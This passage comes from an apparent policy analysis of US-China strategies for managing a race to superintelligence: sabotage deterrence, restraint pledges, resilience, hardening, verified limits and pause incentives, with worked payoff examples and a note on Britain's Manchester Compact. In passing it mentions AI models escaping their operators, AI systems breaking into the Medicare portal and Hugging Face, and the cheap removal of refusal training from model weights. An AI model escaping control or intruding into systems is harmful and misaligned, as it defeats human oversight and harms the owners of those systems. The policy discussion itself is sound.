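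Intentions can also change, which they call the type-shift problem. Let *p* be the probability that a government that is peaceful today will want to dominate its rivals by the time it can. Let *H* be the harm domination would do to a rival, and *c* the cost to that rival of a preventive war. In their model, the rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *H*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination. It would then tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance of domination. If American intentions have a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that they will have done so is about 19 per cent after four years and 23 per cent after five. So even a rival that completely trusted the current president could accept a promise about superintelligence four years away, but not five.

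These figures assume that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. If the rival puts the chance at one half, it can tolerate a 0.4 probability that US intentions are hostile. Patell and Guest base much of their argument on this kind of doubt. A promise only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to make waiting look better than war, and to last until the rival catches up or finds other protection.

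Proposals include several steps the United States could take soon. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, and could tighten the rules that sometimes let a president tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert operation. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave. Some steps could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might make such weapons seem close.

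A stronger commitment would make domination impossible, for example by building only AI systems that can't or won't help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. To trust it, a rival would have to check every advanced system it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor, or make a civilian discovery that turned out to have military uses.

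The most concrete deposit Patell and Guest propose is a large number of American chips kept in a country that Washington doesn't control. American developers would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A United States with superintelligence might recapture them, although it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. Chips abroad may also be exposed to enemies outside the agreement, such as Iran, which has carried out attacks in the Gulf. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept this arrangement today.

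Restraint also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM. An American president can promise not to use a superintelligence against China, but can't promise that it will stay under control. The November 2026 warning in *Qiushi* was about loss of control, so restraint would not address the danger that official Chinese writing describes most clearly.

### Surviving the transition

Mazarr proposes a broader plan called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, whereas under MAIM they would threaten to do so. Mazarr doesn't think they trust each other enough for promises to work alone. The United States would also gather more intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would protect its AI industry and prepare the rest of society to keep functioning during cyberattacks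 and other disasters.

The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so that no country can suddenly impose its will. The main danger is then a series of separate harms, such as an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a model that escapes its operator, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent those. In February 2026 Mazarr predicted that the first such harm could come within months. OpenAI's systems broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July, which fits the prediction. The evidence that progress will stay gradual is weaker. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is not a sudden leap, but the start of recursive self-improvement might look much the same.

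Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Resilience would restore the older kind of stability, in which an attacker could neither cripple its victim nor escape retaliation. But the plan includes American investment that could undermine the reassurance it offers, because Beijing would find it hard to tell whether the investment was meant to keep pace or to win.

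Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. A rival would then gain less from attacking, and American leaders would keep more options whichever country reached AGI first. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it, and the United States could start without a treaty or China's consent.

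Rideout works only if defenders can find countermeasures to a rival's new weapons in time. A country without comparable AI might fail to do so if the rival went through an intelligence recursion. An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises a similar objection and warns that Beijing could mistake American hardening for preparations to seize a monopoly. Rideout would also do little to stop an American company from losing control of its own system, since the strategy deliberately does not try to change the pace of research.

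### Daring a rival to attack

Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with a more confrontational strategy of hardening, secrecy and massive retaliation. Under this strategy, the United States would keep the chance of outright victory, which it would have to give up under MAIM.

Hardening and retaliation reinforce each other. Suppose a rival sees a 0.3 chance that an American project will do it 100 units of harm, and an attack would stop the project with probability 0.7. The attack's expected benefit to the rival is 0.3 × 0.7 × 100, or 21, before any punishment. If the rival has an even chance of being blamed, retaliation must do it more than 42 units of harm to deter it. If hardening cuts the attack's chance of success to 0.3, the expected benefit falls to 9 and the retaliation needed falls to 18. Hiding the project could undo much of this by making the rival more afraid of it. The last row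 of the table assumes that the rival's estimate of the danger doubles.

| American project | Value of an attack | Retaliation needed if the chance of blame is 0.5 | Retaliation needed if the chance of blame is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | More than 42 | More than 105 |
| Hardened | 9 | More than 18 | More than 45 |
| Hardened and hidden | 18 | More than 36 | More than 90 |

In the right-hand column, only a very severe threat deters a saboteur that expects to escape blame, and the saboteur may not believe such a threat if it plans only to spoil a training run. A rival could also strike before the hardening was complete.

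Bunkers would not protect a project from doubts about its models. Delaney points out that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, whether or not it had, and American commanders might then hesitate to use the model for anything important. Delaney suggests that a government choosing this course should also reassure China that it doesn't plan to crush the country. That would be difficult while the government was hiding the project.

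### Agreed limits

An agreement could restrain the project itself, which is the only way to address both of the fears behind MAIM. The mildest version would keep MAIM and add the inspections and joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. A stricter one would ban fully autonomous research or cap compute, and the strictest would halt advanced development.

If either country can use an off-switch to stop the other's data centres without its consent, each gains a quick way to cripple its rival's economy in an unrelated crisis. If both must agree, the leading country can refuse when the switch matters most. A switch that stopped both countries' projects together would discourage misuse, because whoever used it would also stop its own project, but a country that was far behind would lose less than the leader.

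All of these agreements need verification. Patell and Guest discuss chips with built-in mechanisms that could enforce a limit on what they run, but the technology may need several more years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could eventually help monitor arms control. They also want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as through cooperation, partly because China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Delaney recommends research on verification whatever a government thinks of MAIM, since verification would make a pause possible if leaders later wanted one.

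### When a pause serves a country's own interest

A common objection is that no country would stop while its rival might continue. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. The result depends on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and above all how bad a catastrophe would be.

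Some simple numbers show how this works, though they are not Roussel and colleagues' own. Let a safe victory be worth 1 and losing be worth nothing, and let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe. Two equal countries that both pause each have an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A country that races alone wins nine times in ten, so it expects

0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C*.

Pausing is better if *C* is above about 2, meaning that a catastrophe would be roughly twice as bad as victory would be good.

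The answer changes if the rival will race anyway. A country that pauses then gives up most of its chance of winning but cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 per cent, because its rival will probably build the dangerous system instead. Its expected value is 0.1 − 0.135*C* if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races, so pausing is better only if *C* is above about 22.

| Cost of catastrophe above which a country prefers to pause | If the winner takes everything | If the loser keeps half the benefit |
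|---|---|---|
| When its rival also pauses | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Even when its rival races | 21.7 | 10.3 |

Below both thresholds the countries race, and above both they pause whatever the other does. Between the two, in the world Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", each country will pause if it trusts the other to do so and race if it doesn't. As in the table, Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable also helps, because neither country can count on winning a sprint. If one country is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

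The model supports the conclusion that a moratorium need not be against a country's interests, but it doesn't show that leaders see the danger this way. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But in September 2026 Trump was comparing warnings of disaster to hoaxes. If leaders put the risk at 5 per cent instead of 15, the threshold of 2 in the example would rise to about 8.

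### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain wants a deal during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the proposed commitments.

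None of these caps compute or bans automated research. Incident reports and outside checks could still give rivals some of the information they lack, without anyone threatening sabotage to get it. But a commitment to human control depends on the methods for achieving it, and Britain's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

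The plan's main political weakness is that it needs American and Chinese support, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. Trump and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" a few days earlier, so getting that support was not hopeless. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are political statements that no court can enforce.

### Does an agreement still need force?

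Yudkowsky and Hendrycks both think a treaty on advanced AI would need a threat of force behind it. Earlier arms agreements often relied on a weaker penalty, such as the prospect of a renewed arms race. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, either superpower could withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002, and the other could then build whatever defences it liked.

That penalty works only if the country that kept its word can catch up. It might be enough for a cap on data centres, which take years to build, but it would be much weaker against a secret intelligence recursion, which could be nearly over by the time anyone discovered it. The country that kept its word would then have to resort to sabotage or accept defeat, so earlier detection reduces the need for force.

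Any penalty has to leave a country that cheats worse off than if it had complied. In the winner-takes-everything example, suppose the other country can stop half of all attempts to cheat. If a failed attempt returns both countries to the pause, the cheating country loses nothing by trying, and *C* must still be above 2 for the pause to hold. If failure also leaves it 0.2 worse off, the threshold for *C* falls to about 0.5.

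The extra penalty could be sanctions, a forfeited deposit or a halt in chip supplies. Peaceful penalties would deter a country less if it already had enough chips to finish its project. A treaty could narrow the circumstances in which a government would consider an attack, but it probably couldn't eliminate them.

### Which proposals would bind a company?

Most of the proposals are addressed to governments, and several would leave a private laboratory free to race.

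| Proposal | Effect on a private company |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated restraint | Limits mainly what the government does with AI, though the host state could require sovereignty rules in companies' models |
| Resilient Equilibrium | The pledges bind only states; the host state could require companies to protect their systems |
| AGI Rideout | No limit on research; the host state could require or pay for protection |
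| Hardening and retaliation | No limit on research; the host state could impose security and secrecy rules |
| Verified limits or a moratorium | Binding through the host state's law, or directly if the chips themselves enforce the limit |
| Manchester Compact | Binding only if the host state turns it into law |

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so Britain isn't planning to turn the Compact into law first. British law could apply to Google DeepMind's work in London, but most of the other leading laboratories are American, so Congress would matter more than Westminster. Delaney expects Washington to manage AI companies more actively if China starts sabotaging them, which might make such laws easier to pass.

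Limits built into chips would constrain a company most directly, because its managers couldn't simply ignore them. These limits would work best on new chips, and the company would still own its older ones. Depositing chips abroad would also affect companies directly, since they own most of the chips. A laboratory could lose much of its computing power because a president broke a promise, so it would probably demand compensation before agreeing to take part.

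A company can also restrict its own models, but its government may not want it to. A model that refused to help overthrow a foreign government would reassure Beijing only if American officials had to accept the refusal. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two much narrower restrictions, so Chinese officials who followed that dispute would have good reason to doubt that such a rule would last if the Pentagon asked the company to remove it.
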